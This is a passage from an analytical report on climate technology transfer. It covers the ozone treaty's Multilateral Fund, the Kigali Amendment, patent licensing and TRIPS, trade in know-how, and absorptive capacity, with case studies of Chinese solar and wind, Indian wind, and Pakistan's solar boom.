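Patents on the substitutes rose gradually after the 1987 treaty, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had developed the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market, patents should have jumped immediately. Chemists had known the molecules on paper for decades, but they still had to test them for toxicity and adapt them to each use. Dugoua concludes that the treaty's binding limits and trade restrictions gave companies a reason to do this work. So the cheap substitutes were partly a result of the treaty.

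This study separates the treaty's effect from that of substitutes that might already have existed, but it does not measure the effect of the Fund, which did not exist when the patents began to rise. None of the Fund's evaluations compares the factories it converted with similar ones that received nothing, and because the Fund has projects in 144 countries, few places are left for such a comparison.

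Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the money mattered. First, China and India made it a condition of joining. Both were major exporters, and the treaty would have been much weaker without them. Their negotiating position does not prove that they would have stayed out without the money, since the trade limits would have hurt them too. Second, Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, found that access to the Fund was a major reason for China's ratification.

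Zhao compared two ways the Fund paid for reductions in CFC use within China. At first it paid factory by factory, but when one factory stopped using CFCs, another could start or expand. Later it paid for whole industries and tied the money to a national reduction. Zhao found the second approach far more effective because it closed such loopholes. Cheaper substitutes were available under both approaches, so they cannot easily explain the whole difference. They may explain some of it, because payment by industry came later, when the substitutes were better established. Even so, this is the best evidence that the Fund's design had an effect of its own.

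### The Kigali Amendment

The Fund became part of climate policy because of a side effect of the phase-out. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and their first substitutes with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but can trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. A fund that considered only ozone damage would have no reason to favour coolants that trap less heat. By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

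In October 2016, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the treaty. Rich countries have been cutting since 2019 and must reach an 85 per cent reduction by 2036. Most poorer countries began in 2024 and must cut 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group, which includes India, starts in 2028 and must cut 85 per cent by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) counts 175 ratifications and projects that the cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Secretariat argues that this treaty suits HFCs better than the climate convention does, because it limits production and consumption rather than emissions. Governments can count cylinders at factories and customs posts more easily than they can count leaks from millions of air conditioners.

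World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. One year's fall is encouraging but is weak evidence of the Fund's effect. The Fund has so far approved USD 174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, an average of about USD 1.9 million each. Its task is widening. It now has separate money for energy efficiency, and the Secretariat promotes better building design, fans and maintenance as well as new gases. The incremental cost of designing a building to stay cooler is much harder to calculate than that of switching to a new coolant.

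The formula decides only how donors divide the bill, and the latest funding round shows that they can still negotiate a smaller one. In November 2026, again in Kigali, governments agreed on USD 695 million for 2027 to 2029. Only USD 360 million of that is new, and the rest is unspent money from earlier years. The expert panel had estimated the need at USD 1.23 to 1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the package covers 41 to 57 per cent of it. The previous round, in 2023, had been the largest ever at just under USD 1 billion, as IISD reported. The Ozone Secretariat calls the new total adequate, and the large unspent balance suggests that slow spending was part of the reason for the cut.

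### Which features would travel

Ozone was an easier problem than climate change. Kelly cites the World Bank's 1993 *World Development Report*, which noted that no economy depended on ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas greenhouse gases come from energy and transport. A few large producers made most of the chemicals. China alone received over USD 450 million, equal to about 30 per cent of all the money the Fund had approved by then.

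The same treaty rules and Fund had a harder time with methyl bromide than with CFCs because these conditions were weaker. Farmers use methyl bromide to fumigate soil and grain stores. Its users are many and scattered, and the substitutes are less certain because they depend on the crop and need field trials. Rich countries were due to give it up in 2005, but the United States and ten others obtained exemptions for that year. In 2012 ICF warned that up to 30 poorer countries might need further cuts to meet their 2015 deadline.

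A fund for a broad technology could still copy several features:

- contributions divided by a formula,
- equal votes for recipients,
- paid national offices,
- an independent panel that estimates needs, and
- payment for a whole industry's results instead of single projects.

None of these requires a short list of chemicals, although the last one needs a result that somebody can measure every year.

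The incremental-cost rule would be harder to copy. The imaginary country's solar plant may now be cheaper than a gas plant, so its incremental cost is zero or less. A fund that followed the rule strictly would pay nothing, even though nobody in the country can repair an inverter. The country would need money for instructors, spare parts and trial projects. A committee could make these eligible, as the ozone committee did with national offices, but it would have to decide how much learning to fund without a baseline.

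Deadlines and trade limits are even harder to copy. They worked because everyone wanted to eliminate the same products, which customs officers can recognise. When the aim is to spread a technology, there may be nothing to ban, and cutting off countries that don't join would hurt the people the scheme is meant to help.

The ozone fund is mixed evidence on the effects of donor control. Steadier money and shared decisions probably helped it do its job, and it could plan over decades, which the CTCN cannot. But it tracked learning no better than the climate funds did, because its job was to remove tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals. Giving recipients more power would therefore not be enough unless they also used it to make learning a target. Money could not solve every problem for recipients either. A firm that wanted to make the substitute chemicals itself, instead of buying them, sometimes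 needed a licence that the patent owner was reluctant to sell.

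## Patents, licences and unwritten know-how

A firm that wants to make a foreign technology instead of buying it may need the owner's legal permission, in the form of a patent licence, and the unwritten know-how of the owner's engineers. Climate negotiators have argued mostly about the licences.

### What a patent discloses

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the application. In return, the patent office publishes a description that should allow a skilled person to reproduce the invention. A patent applies only in the country that granted it. If a German company patents an inverter only in Germany, anyone may copy it in Kenya, but they cannot sell the copies in Germany.

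Suppose a firm in the imaginary solar country now wants to make inverters. The patent on a good foreign model contains drawings of the circuit, an explanation of why it wastes less power, and numbered claims that define what others may not copy. A competent engineer could probably use the patent to build an inverter that works on a laboratory bench.

A factory needs much more information than a patent has to disclose. The patent can leave out the control software, the names of suppliers whose parts survive desert heat, and the test routine that catches faulty units. Inventors often apply before mass production begins, when they may not know these things yet. Companies usually keep what they learn later as trade secrets, which have no expiry date. *Patents and clean energy* (2010), a joint report by UNEP, the European Patent Office and ICTSD, a trade think tank, acknowledges that patents do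 not always disclose enough for people to use or improve a technology locally.

### How a licence works

A licence is a contract in which the owner lets someone else use the invention, usually for a fee and within an agreed territory. The inverter firm might pay USD 500,000 at the start and then 4 per cent of its sales. If it sells 5,000 inverters a year at USD 2,000 each, its sales are USD 10 million and the yearly royalty is USD 400,000. If its profit margin before royalties is 8 per cent, the royalty takes half its profit.

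A contract that covers only the patent protects the firm from a lawsuit by the patent's owner. The firm can also pay for drawings, software, training and visits from the owner's engineers. This costs more because the owner gives up its engineers' time and may be training a competitor.

Owners can refuse to license, often for good commercial reasons. Shashikant (2009), a legal adviser to the advocacy group Third World Network, notes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Technology Transfer Issues* that exporting the finished product may be easier, the licensee may become a rival, and the fee may not cover the cost and risk. Owners who do agree may demand exclusive rights to any improvement the licensee makes, forbid it to challenge the patent, or make it buy other things as part of a package. Governments may outlaw such conditions when they harm competition.

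### What the TRIPS agreement allows

That power comes from the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which sets minimum standards for members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). TRIPS requires 20-year patents in nearly all fields of technology, but it lets a government issue a *compulsory licence*, which allows someone to use a patented invention without the owner's consent. Normally the user must first have tried to get an ordinary licence on reasonable terms. The owner must receive adequate payment, and most of the goods made under the licence must go to the home market. The last condition matters a great deal to small countries, because their home markets may not be able to support an inverter factory.

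Governments have used compulsory licences infrequently, and mainly for medicines. A Brazilian official said his country had issued only one, for the AIDS drug efavirenz, according to Common Dreams (2009), an American news and opinion site. WTO members had confirmed in the 2001 Doha Declaration that countries could use these powers to protect public health. Barton (2008), in testimony to the US Senate, found that decision easy to understand because the poorest countries made up at most about 2 per cent of the world market for medicines. He also said the United States had since tried to narrow some of these powers through bilateral trade deals.

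The same reasoning makes a climate version harder to agree on. The countries that have pressed hardest for it include China, India and Brazil, which are among the most valuable markets for clean technology, so companies would lose much more than they did in the poorest countries' medicine markets. Newer trade agreements also limit other ways of obtaining technology. Perrone cites an OECD study that found that 58 per cent of the regional trade agreements signed between 2010 and 2018 prohibit governments from requiring technology transfer.

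The text of Article 66.2 of TRIPS is more generous. Developed countries "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to transfer technology to the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states. India told the WTO that there had been little effort to carry this out. Shashikant cites a 2008 study by Moon, who found a "rather weak" record in the developed countries' own reports, though the reports improved after 2003, when the WTO began to require them every year. SDG Action suggests that donors decide what to offer by using the technology needs assessments that countries already write. This would cost little and make the duty more specific.

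But the article does not cover India, Kenya or most other developing countries. The least developed countries do not have to apply most of TRIPS until July 2034, so a patent exemption would change little for them at home.

### The demands and what became of them

At Copenhagen in 2009, poorer countries wanted looser patent rules, including compulsory licences, shorter patents and *patent pools*, in which several owners offer their patents together on standard terms. They also asked for a review of the limits in TRIPS, and some wanted a fund to buy rights. Brazil, India and China wanted to be sure that the options available for medicines would also cover renewable energy. Companies including General Electric and Microsoft formed the Innovation, Development and Employment Alliance to oppose these proposals.

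Rich countries refused, and the Copenhagen draft on technology was full of brackets, which mark words that governments have not agreed on. Neither the Technology Mechanism nor the Paris Agreement gave poorer countries any rights to patents. By 2015 the Technology Executive Committee had made no recommendations on what patent rules would suit climate policy, and Perrone wrote in 2022 that the subject remained outside the debate. In its 2022 climate pledge, India still asked rich countries to exempt developing countries from intellectual property costs.

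In theory, stronger patents can either encourage or hinder technology transfer. The economist Keith Maskus separated two effects. In the *market-expansion effect*, a company is more willing to bring its technology to a country where rivals cannot copy it. In the *market-power effect*, a company that faces no copies can charge more and sell less. The net result depends on how easily local firms could copy the technology and how many rival products exist.

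Shashikant's best example for the critics is the Indian drug industry. Before 1970, when India still granted drug patents, Indian firms supplied 32 per cent of the home market. After it stopped, their share eventually rose to 77 per cent and India became a net exporter. Foreign investment continued. This is good evidence that weak patents can help a country that already has capable chemists, but it is a less useful guide for countries without them.

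### Where no patent is in force

In many poor countries, there are no clean energy patents to exempt. *Patents and clean energy* found that inventors in six rich countries (Japan, the United States, Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and France) made almost 80 per cent of the patent applications in the energy fields it studied. They filed mostly in one another's countries, followed by China, and filed very few applications in India.

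UNEP's *Under One Per Cent of Clean Energy Technology Patents Filed in Africa* (2013) summarises a later count, made with the European Patent Office. Fewer than one in a hundred clean-energy applications were filed in Africa, and most of those were in South Africa. Copenhagen Economics' *Intellectual property rights and the transfer of climate change technology*, a report for the European Commission, examined seven technologies between 1998 and 2008. It concluded that patents could not be an obstacle in the vast majority of developing countries, because hardly any existed there. The Commission was a party to the dispute, but anyone can check a count of patents, and the other counts show the same pattern.

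A Kenyan firm could often copy a foreign design legally, but few do. One reason is that the firm could not export to the rich countries where the owner has patented the design. A factory that needs a large market to cover its costs may therefore be unprofitable.

UNEP also sees the lack of patents as a drawback, because companies without protection may be reluctant to share know-how. UNEP's co-author, a patent office, has an institutional interest in that argument. Jee, Hötte and colleagues (2024) found little support for it in *Making intellectual property rights work for climate technology transfer and innovation*. They interviewed 20 people, five each in Bangladesh, India, Kenya and South Africa, and found that patents played no significant role, either as a barrier or as an encouragement. A foreign entrepreneur in Bangladesh thought weak enforcement was unlikely to deter a company with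 a strong enough business case. In Kenya, interviewees said foreign firms ran little risk of being copied because few people there could reverse-engineer complex equipment.

Twenty interviews are too few to settle the matter, and the German development ministry commissioned the work. Jee and colleagues saw no clear case for weakening TRIPS or for keeping it as it is. They were more positive about trademarks and about *utility models*, which protect small improvements and are easier to obtain than patents but expire sooner. Utility models suit the inventions usually needed to adapt a technology, such as a better bracket or a cheaper filter. Kenya receives many more applications for them than for patents.

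### Where several owners compete

Patents are in force in large emerging economies, where their effect depends on how many alternatives a buyer has. *Intellectual Property and Access to Clean Energy Technologies in Developing Countries* (Barton, 2007) compared solar panels, biofuels and wind power with medicines, mainly in China, India and Brazil. A patent on a new drug may leave a patient with no other treatment. In the three energy sectors, Barton found that the basic designs had long been out of patent and that firms mostly held patents on improvements. These firms competed with one another and with other sources of energy, which limited what they could charge.

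Broad patents can still shut out a competitor. In the 1990s the American turbine maker Kenetech persuaded US trade authorities to bar imports of variable-speed turbines from its German rival Enercon because they infringed a Kenetech patent. Enercon had skilled engineers and its own design, but the patent closed a major market to it. American buyers were only inconvenienced, since they could choose other turbines. Barton's conclusion is therefore more reassuring for a country that wants to use wind power than for one that wants to make turbines for export.

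The survey in *Patents and clean energy* asked patent owners about their practices. About 500 organisations were approached with help from business associations, and 160 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were companies, and only about 4 per cent of all respondents had headquarters in developing countries.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Licences to developing countries in the past three years | None: 58%; rarely: 25%; occasionally: 12%; frequently: 5% |
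| Was patent protection in the recipient country a factor? | Yes: 82% |
| Were skills and infrastructure, market conditions or the investment climate factors? | Yes: 85–87% for each |
| Was patent protection a compelling reason to license? | Yes: 25%, against 13–16% for the other factors |
| Would you offer easier terms to poorer countries? | Yes: 70% |

Owners clearly care about patent protection, but most do not consider it decisive. Although 70 per cent said they would offer easier terms, only 20 per cent would make them "much more" or "substantially" more accommodating. These answers also reflect owners' intentions rather than the contracts they signed. The report acknowledges that nobody had surveyed the firms seeking licences, who could have said how often owners turned them down.

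Dussaux, Dechezleprêtre and Glachant (2021), in *Intellectual property rights protection and the international transfer of low-carbon technologies*, used trade and investment data to look for the effect of patent rules. They covered eight technologies from 2006 to 2015. They scored each country's protection from 0 to 10 by multiplying business executives' ratings of it by an index of how well the courts work, then rescaling the result. For trade, they tracked the same pairs of countries over time, which removes the influence of constant factors such as distance or language. They also controlled for income, tariffs and environmental rules.

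Worldwide, a one-point rise in the score was associated with 55 per cent more solar panel imports and 54 per cent more wind equipment imports. One point is more than twice the typical variation within a country over the period. The results for countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are more relevant here, and they show no statistically significant effect on imports of any of the eight technologies. For solar panels, the best estimate is a fall of 37 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly a quarter. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out either side's theory.

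Stronger protection did go with more foreign investment in these countries for six of the eight technologies. For solar panels, one more point of protection went with about 43 per cent more deals. This is the best quantitative evidence for the rich countries' position. Investment also transfers more know-how than trade, because a foreign company that builds a factory has to train people to run it. Dussaux, Dechezleprêtre and Glachant (2022) report the same contrast between trade and investment in the published version, *The impact of intellectual property rights protection on low-carbon trade*.

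Two features of the investment data weaken the result. Most pairs of countries had no deals, so Dussaux and colleagues could not compare the same pairs over time, and some unmeasured difference between countries may explain part of the pattern. They also counted a deal only if the investor had filed a low-carbon patent in the recipient country. Dechezleprêtre and co-authors had earlier found that stricter rules lead foreigners to file more patents, so a company that would have invested anyway could enter the data only because better protection made filing worthwhile.

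Even at face value, the gains vary widely between countries. Dussaux and colleagues estimate that if protection rose to the world average, roughly China's level in 2015, low-carbon deals would grow by at least 4 per cent in India, 20 per cent in Indonesia and 28 per cent in Brazil. For India, that is a small gain from a politically difficult reform.

### Where one owner controls the best option

The critics' best-known case is that of Indian chemical companies that made CFCs. The Montreal Protocol required them to stop, and in the 1990s they wanted to make HFC-134a, a substitute used in refrigerators and car air conditioners, but could not get a licence. According to *The Montreal Protocol*, a 1997 account by the Indian organisation Development Alternatives, they could not even apply for conversion money without a technology agreement. South Korean firms complained of similar refusals.

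The licence was not the only obstacle. World Bank advisers had suggested that new HFC-134a plants made no economic sense in developing countries that used less than 15,000 tonnes a year. Most factories in poorer countries needed only to use the substitutes, which they could buy, so the refusals mainly hurt firms that had been producers and now risked having to buy from others. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change noted in *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* (2000) that there had been few formal transfer agreements under the ozone treaty, but it considered the Multilateral Fund a key factor in spreading technology.

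One Indian company, SRF, got round the problem by developing its own way of making HFC-134a. Later it wanted to sell the purer grade used in medicines. Although SRF had made the chemical for years, it still needed help to meet the stricter standard, and it bought DuPont's business in that product. The deal included the brand and the know-how to build a plant that met pharmaceutical standards, and DuPont agreed to supply the product until the authorities approved SRF's plant.

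A company that invents its own way of making a chemical can still be blocked by a patent on the chemical's *use*. HFO-1234yf, a newer coolant for cars, traps far less heat than HFC-134a. In 2012 the Indian patent office granted the American company Honeywell a patent covering blends of such chemicals and their use in car air conditioning. *A monopoly like none other*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth*, argues that an Indian company with its own production method still could not sell the coolant. The Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development's *Status of Patents and Legal Challenges* (2021) is more cautious, saying that without a licence such firms could be kept out of their home market and important export markets, at least until courts had decided the challenges to these patents. Carmakers can use carbon dioxide as a coolant instead, but they have to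 redesign the air-conditioning system.

The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American policy group, disputes that patents are a barrier to replacing HFCs, as Cooling Post's *Patents no barrier to HFC phase-down* reported before the Kigali Amendment. But two of its analysts, Seidel and Ye (2015), recommended in *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* that estimates of the Multilateral Fund's needs continue to include possible licence and transfer fees, since the newest substitutes were the most likely to be under patent. The ozone treaty therefore already has a fund that can help pay for patent rights, a modest version of what poorer countries requested in Copenhagen. This arrangement works for a few chemicals with known owners. The World Energy Council, an industry body, argues that the ozone experience is a poor comparison for clean energy as a whole, and it is right about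 solar panels.

The three situations need different remedies:

| Situation | Example | What the patent does | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patent in force locally | Most clean-energy technology in most of Africa | Nothing at home, but it can block exports | Know-how, training and finance |
| Several owners with rival products | Solar panels, wind turbines | Raises the price of some designs and sometimes closes an export market | Competition and a choice of licensors |
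| One or a few owners with no close substitute | HFO-1234yf in cars | Lets the owner set the price or refuse | Money for licence fees, legal challenges, compulsory licences |

A general patent exemption for climate technology would be too blunt. It would do nothing in the poorest countries and might discourage some investment in the middle group. But refusing to discuss patents at all, as rich countries did in Paris, leaves the last group without a remedy in the climate convention. New technologies such as synthetic fuels and clean manufacturing may well fall into that group because their basic patents have not expired, a concern Jee and colleagues also note.

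### Why know-how matters more

A compulsory licence lets a competitor use a patent without the owner's consent, but it does not require the owner's engineers to help. If the imaginary solar country issued one for the inverter, the local firm could build the inverter without fear of a patent lawsuit, but it would still have to work out the software, suppliers and test routine by itself.

In 2013 UNEP and the European Patent Office listed the main obstacles to technology transfer in Africa as poor access to companies' know-how, too few skilled staff, weak scientific infrastructure and unfavourable market conditions. A lack of skills can also explain why there are no disputes. Kenya's limited ability to copy equipment reassures foreign companies, but it also makes it hard for Kenyans to adopt technologies that depend on local skills.

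Technology owners have mixed feelings about skilled partners. In the licensing survey, 87 per cent said that skills and infrastructure affected their decision, presumably because they wanted a partner who could run the equipment properly. But Perrone cites research suggesting that a country's ability to absorb technology can discourage transfer, because companies fear losing control of the most profitable work. Both effects are plausible, since a company may want a licensee that can make the product but not improve it. Secrecy is the natural tool for this, and companies with closed AI models also rely on it.

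Governments can also withhold know-how. China obtained much of its early clean technology from foreign companies, partly by requiring joint ventures, and has since become the leading maker of batteries and solar panels. In July 2025 its commerce and science ministries added methods for making battery cathode materials, and some for processing lithium, to the list of technologies that need a government licence for export. The rule covers investment and technical cooperation as well as sales, so a Chinese company may need permission before its engineers can set up the process in a factory abroad. A December 2022 government draft had proposed similar restrictions on methods for making the large silicon wafers used in solar cells.

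These controls do not fit the old dispute, because the holder of the technology is itself a developing country under the climate convention and mostly restricts process knowledge, which a patent exemption would not release. A government that wants a battery factory can still buy the machines and read the published patents. Experienced teams that will stay until the factory's output is reliable are scarce, and a foreign ministry official may now decide whether one can come.

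## Absorptive capacity: why the same technology took root in some countries

Visiting engineers can teach only as much as their trainees can learn. Around 2000, firms in many countries could buy the machines that make solar cells. Chinese firms bought them, and within a decade China was making more cells than any other country, while most countries never started making them. One explanation is that Chinese firms had more *absorptive capacity*, the ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge.

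### Why a firm has to know something already

Economists traditionally assumed that research produces only new information, and that a firm would do less of it if rivals could copy the results. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that research also teaches a firm to understand what others have found. Their model, slightly simplified, is:

K = R + a(R) × (s × C + U)

K is the firm's total knowledge and R is its own research. The bracket contains the outside knowledge, where C is competitors' research, s is the share of it that leaks out, and U is knowledge from universities and government laboratories. The firm can use a fraction a(R) of this outside knowledge, and that fraction rises as the firm does more research of its own.

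Take two firms that want to make inverters, with 100 units of outside knowledge available to both.

| | Own research | Fraction absorbed | Total with 100 outside units | Total with 200 outside units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5 | 10% | 15 | 25 |
| Experienced firm | 20 | 60% | 80 | 140 |

Doubling the outside pool adds 10 units to the beginner's total and 60 to the experienced firm's, so making more knowledge available to everyone widens the gap. If the beginner raised its own research from 5 units to 20, it would gain 65 units, 15 from its own discoveries and 50 from the outside pool. With the doubled pool, it would gain 115. Leaks between competitors can therefore encourage research, because they give a firm more to learn if it knows enough to understand them.

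The fraction a firm absorbs also depends on the knowledge itself. In *Absorptive capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that outside knowledge is harder to absorb when it is complex, unwritten, fast-moving or not aimed at the firm's needs, and that the firm's own research matters most in these cases. Some knowledge can be used without any expertise, so a firm's research makes no difference to how much it absorbs. If both inverter firms could absorb 90 per cent of the 100 units, they would end with 95 and 110. Using a finished solar panel is close to this easy extreme, while purifying the silicon for one is close to the difficult end.

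A firm that stops learning in a fast-moving field may never catch up, even if it behaves sensibly at every stage. Cohen and Levinthal call this *lockout*. The firm misses the signs that a technology is becoming valuable, so it sees no reason to invest. By the time it notices, catching up costs more because each step builds on earlier ones.

The theory of absorptive capacity is about firms. A country also learns through its schools, suppliers, officials and returning migrants, so applying the theory to countries means considering much more than research.

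### Chinese solar: machines, returnees and foreign buyers

Solar panels are made in four stages: purifying silicon, growing it into blocks and slicing these into thin wafers, turning the wafers into cells, and joining the cells into a module, the finished panel. In 2003 Chinese firms made 1.6 per cent of the world's cells and modules. Their share reached 27 per cent in 2007 and 35 per cent in 2008, when China was the largest producer. For *Innovation and international technology transfer* (2010), de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière interviewed people at Chinese solar companies and analysed patents to find out how this happened.

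Chinese solar firms first bought machines. In 2009, 15 suppliers offered complete production lines for cells and 26 offered them for modules, so no single supplier could keep a newcomer out. The suppliers usually trained the buyer's engineers and technicians. Chinese firms then began to adapt the lines, for example by using workers in place of some expensive machines. By 2009 some Chinese companies sold individual machines, but almost none could supply a complete line.

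Chinese solar firms also recruited people who had learned the business abroad. The founder of Suntech, China's largest solar company at the time, had studied at the University of New South Wales in Australia and worked for an Australian solar company. At the three largest Chinese firms, an average of 61 per cent of board members had studied or worked abroad. Employees then spread know-how by changing jobs or starting companies, to the point that the nine biggest firms agreed not to hire one another's skilled staff.

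Experienced people helped even with buying machines. Suntech opened its first line, with a capacity of 10 megawatts, in 2002. According to *Revisiting the history books*, an account on the University of New South Wales's website, Ted Szpitalak was one of the Australians behind the company's success. Since the 1980s he had bought largely second-hand equipment for the university's solar laboratories and got it working, and this experience later had a big impact on the Chinese industry. A beginner would struggle to choose used machines from different makers and run them together. The university has an interest in stressing its own graduates' role, but the figures on board members support its account.

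Chinese solar panel manufacturers also relied on foreign customers. China accounted for about 2.2 per cent of world demand for solar panels in 2009 and exported more than 95 per cent of its output. Germany and Spain guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, so their consumers paid for much of the Chinese industry's growth. Foreign investment played a smaller part, since only three of the nine largest manufacturers had foreign investors and these three had entered late. De la Tour and colleagues knew of only one licence.

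Taken literally, the formula fits this case badly. Large Chinese solar firms spent between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of their 2008 sales on research, while the foreign competitors in the comparison spent 1.4 to 5 per cent. The Chinese firms still absorbed a great deal because their managers and engineers had learned elsewhere. The formula works better if R includes everything a firm's people already know.

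Chinese firms did much worse where the knowledge was harder to learn. In 2007 China made only 2.5 per cent of the world's purified silicon and less than 5 per cent of its wafers. The principles of the main purification process had been public for decades, but a producer can compete only if it controls many chemical reactions precisely, and established companies kept their methods for doing so secret. Chinese public institutions therefore financed a large research effort of their own.

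By 2024 China supplied 90 per cent of the world's wafers and purified silicon and 80 per cent of its modules, according to the International Energy Agency's *Recent trends*. WIPO's *Photovoltaics* (2017), a UN study of the industry, describes how leading firms increased their research and patenting as competition grew. China thus reached the *produce* level in the easier stages with little formal research, but needed research for the harder stages and for the *invent* level.

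### Wind in China and India: licences, joint design and local-content rules

A newcomer can't start making wind turbines simply by buying a complete factory, because the turbines are too large and complex. Chinese and Indian firms instead learned from foreign designers, starting with small German companies, which had less to lose from a new competitor than the market leaders did.

Goldwind, a company from Xinjiang in western China, made its first turbines in the late 1990s under a licence from Jacobs, then licensed a slightly larger model from REpower. It went on to work with the design firm Vensys on much larger turbines that need no gearbox, and in 2008 it bought a controlling stake in Vensys. Goldwind's engineers had learned to build other firms' designs under licence, and through joint design they also learned the reasons for each design choice, which they needed to know to adapt a turbine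 to desert sand or a weak grid.

An Indian textile businessman founded Suzlon in 1995, and the company began with an agreement with Südwind. When Südwind went bankrupt, Suzlon hired some of its engineers and set up design work in Europe. By the mid-2000s it had about half of the Indian market and was one of the world's five largest turbine makers. Suzlon succeeded in learning the technology but ran up heavy debts, and in 2015 it sold REpower, which it had bought control of in 2007, to reduce them.

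Many of these firms' wind farms later earned carbon credits, but the companies had usually found their foreign partners without them.

Both governments also favoured local manufacturing. A *local-content rule* requires a minimum share of a product's value to come from inside the country. From 2005 Chinese wind farms had to use turbines with at least 70 per cent local content, so turbine makers had to find or train Chinese suppliers. The Spanish company Gamesa did this, and its suppliers then also sold parts to its Chinese competitors. Chinese makers' share of new turbines rose from less than a third in 2005 to almost nine-tenths in 2010. China dropped the rule in 2009 after foreign complaints.

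This was not due to the rule alone. State-owned power companies bought most of the turbines, and state banks lent cheaply to the manufacturers. But the rule did give foreign companies a reason to teach local suppliers. This worked because China was about to become the largest wind market in the world and already had thousands of engineering firms that could make castings, gears and electrical parts.

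India relied more on import duties, which for a time made it cheaper to import parts than complete turbines. It later tried a local-content requirement for solar power, but developers avoided the first version by importing a type of panel it did not cover. The United States challenged the requirement at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against India in 2016.

A small country would find such rules even harder to use. If the imaginary solar country bought 25 wind turbines a year, no blade maker would build a factory for them, so a 70 per cent rule would raise the price of wind power or stop construction. Exports offer a way round this problem. The IEA describes Morocco as an emerging centre for blade manufacturing and projects that Morocco and its neighbours will supply around 5 per cent of the European Union's wind imports by 2035.

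### Pakistan: many panels, little production

Pakistan's experience is almost the opposite of China's early solar history. Pakistani homes, farms and businesses installed 27 gigawatts of solar panels in the two years to June 2025, as much capacity as all the country's operating coal, gas and oil plants. Jones, Imran and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* that these panels raised the country's solar total to 38 gigawatts and generated 28 per cent of its electricity.

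Nobody knows exactly how much solar capacity Pakistan has, because many owners never connect their panels to the grid. One study estimated 27.5 gigawatts by extrapolating from satellite images, and 33 gigawatts for the same date from interviews with 5,300 households and businesses. Even the lower figure would be a large expansion. pv magazine (2026) reported that the total had reached about 51 gigawatts by March 2026. IEA-PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) ranks Pakistan eighth in the world by solar capacity at the end of 2025.

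Pakistanis bought panels because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable. A home system with a medium-sized battery produces electricity for about half the grid price. The average price of imported panels also fell from USD 0.35 a watt in 2017 to roughly USD 0.08 in 2025, according to the Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge*, and for most of that time the government charged no duty or sales tax on them. At 8 cents a watt, the panels for the imaginary 50-megawatt plant would cost USD 4 million, about a tenth of the plant's total price.

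Jones and colleagues list several causes of Pakistan's solar boom, none of them a climate fund or a technology transfer programme. They estimate that solar power had saved the country more than USD 12 billion in oil and gas imports by February 2026. By 2025 solar panels ran 61 per cent of its irrigation wells, up from almost none in 2022. But the panels were affordable mostly to better-off households, and cheaper pumping increases the risk that farmers will exhaust the groundwater.

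Nearly all the panels came from China. In 2025 Pakistan's government introduced a 10 per cent sales tax on imported panels, partly to encourage local factories. In June 2026 it was still finalising a policy to move from assembling panels to making them (Soomro 2026, *Pakistan taking steps for production of batteries for solar panels*). Naeem, Ijaz and colleagues (2025), researchers at an Islamabad institute, examined whether special economic zones could attract solar manufacturing and what stood in the way.

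Pakistan is therefore at the level of *use* for panel-making technology, but its capability in solar power as a whole is greater. Local dealers and installers have put panels on millions of roofs and connected them to pumps, batteries and air conditioners. Many of them can presumably repair and adapt a small system.

The installers' skill is hard to judge from the available figures. To estimate output, Jones and colleagues assumed that the average system produces 16.7 per cent of its theoretical maximum, while well-maintained home systems can reach 20 per cent. They attribute lower output to dirt and poor installation, among other causes. A gap of about a sixth would leave room for better training, but it comes from a modelling assumption. Measuring the real gap would require inspecting a sample of roofs.

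Pakistan's lack of panel factories is not necessarily a failure. In 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many solar modules as were installed, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, and the IEA reports that the ten largest solar manufacturers lost USD 4.5 billion that year. A new Pakistani factory would have to compete with companies that sell below cost. Pakistan would probably gain more from engineers who can manage a grid whose demand now peaks after sunset, skilled battery installers, and firms that can repair inverters.

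Imports can also fall quickly. In December 2025 Pakistan imported USD 11.8 million of panels, the lowest monthly figure in about four years, according to Business Recorder's *Solar adoption*, which describes the drop as a lull rather than a reversal. Other countries have joined the boom on a smaller scale. In the year to June 2025, South Africa imported 3,784 megawatts of panels and Nigeria 1,721, according to the Payne Institute's *Africa’s Solar Inflection Point*.

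### Evidence across countries

Individual cases can mislead, since people choose to write about the striking ones. Economists have also tried to measure absorptive capacity across many countries, usually through its effect on productivity. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, use a simple model in which a country's productivity grows in two ways:

growth = gains from its own innovation + m × (1/p − 1)

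Here p is the country's productivity as a fraction of the world's best, and m measures how intensively it imitates. A country at a fifth of the best level has p = 0.2, so the bracket equals 4. If m is 0.02, imitation adds 8 percentage points a year to growth. For a country at four-fifths of the best level, the bracket is 0.25, and the same m adds half a percentage point. Poor countries should therefore catch up quickly, and some have.

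But the imitation rate m may be lower in poor countries. If it were 0.002 in the poorer country, imitation would add only 0.8 points. Aghion and Jaravel describe a model by Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes in which a country that is further behind needs more skilled workers to catch up. As a result, some countries in the model converge with the richest while others fall further behind.

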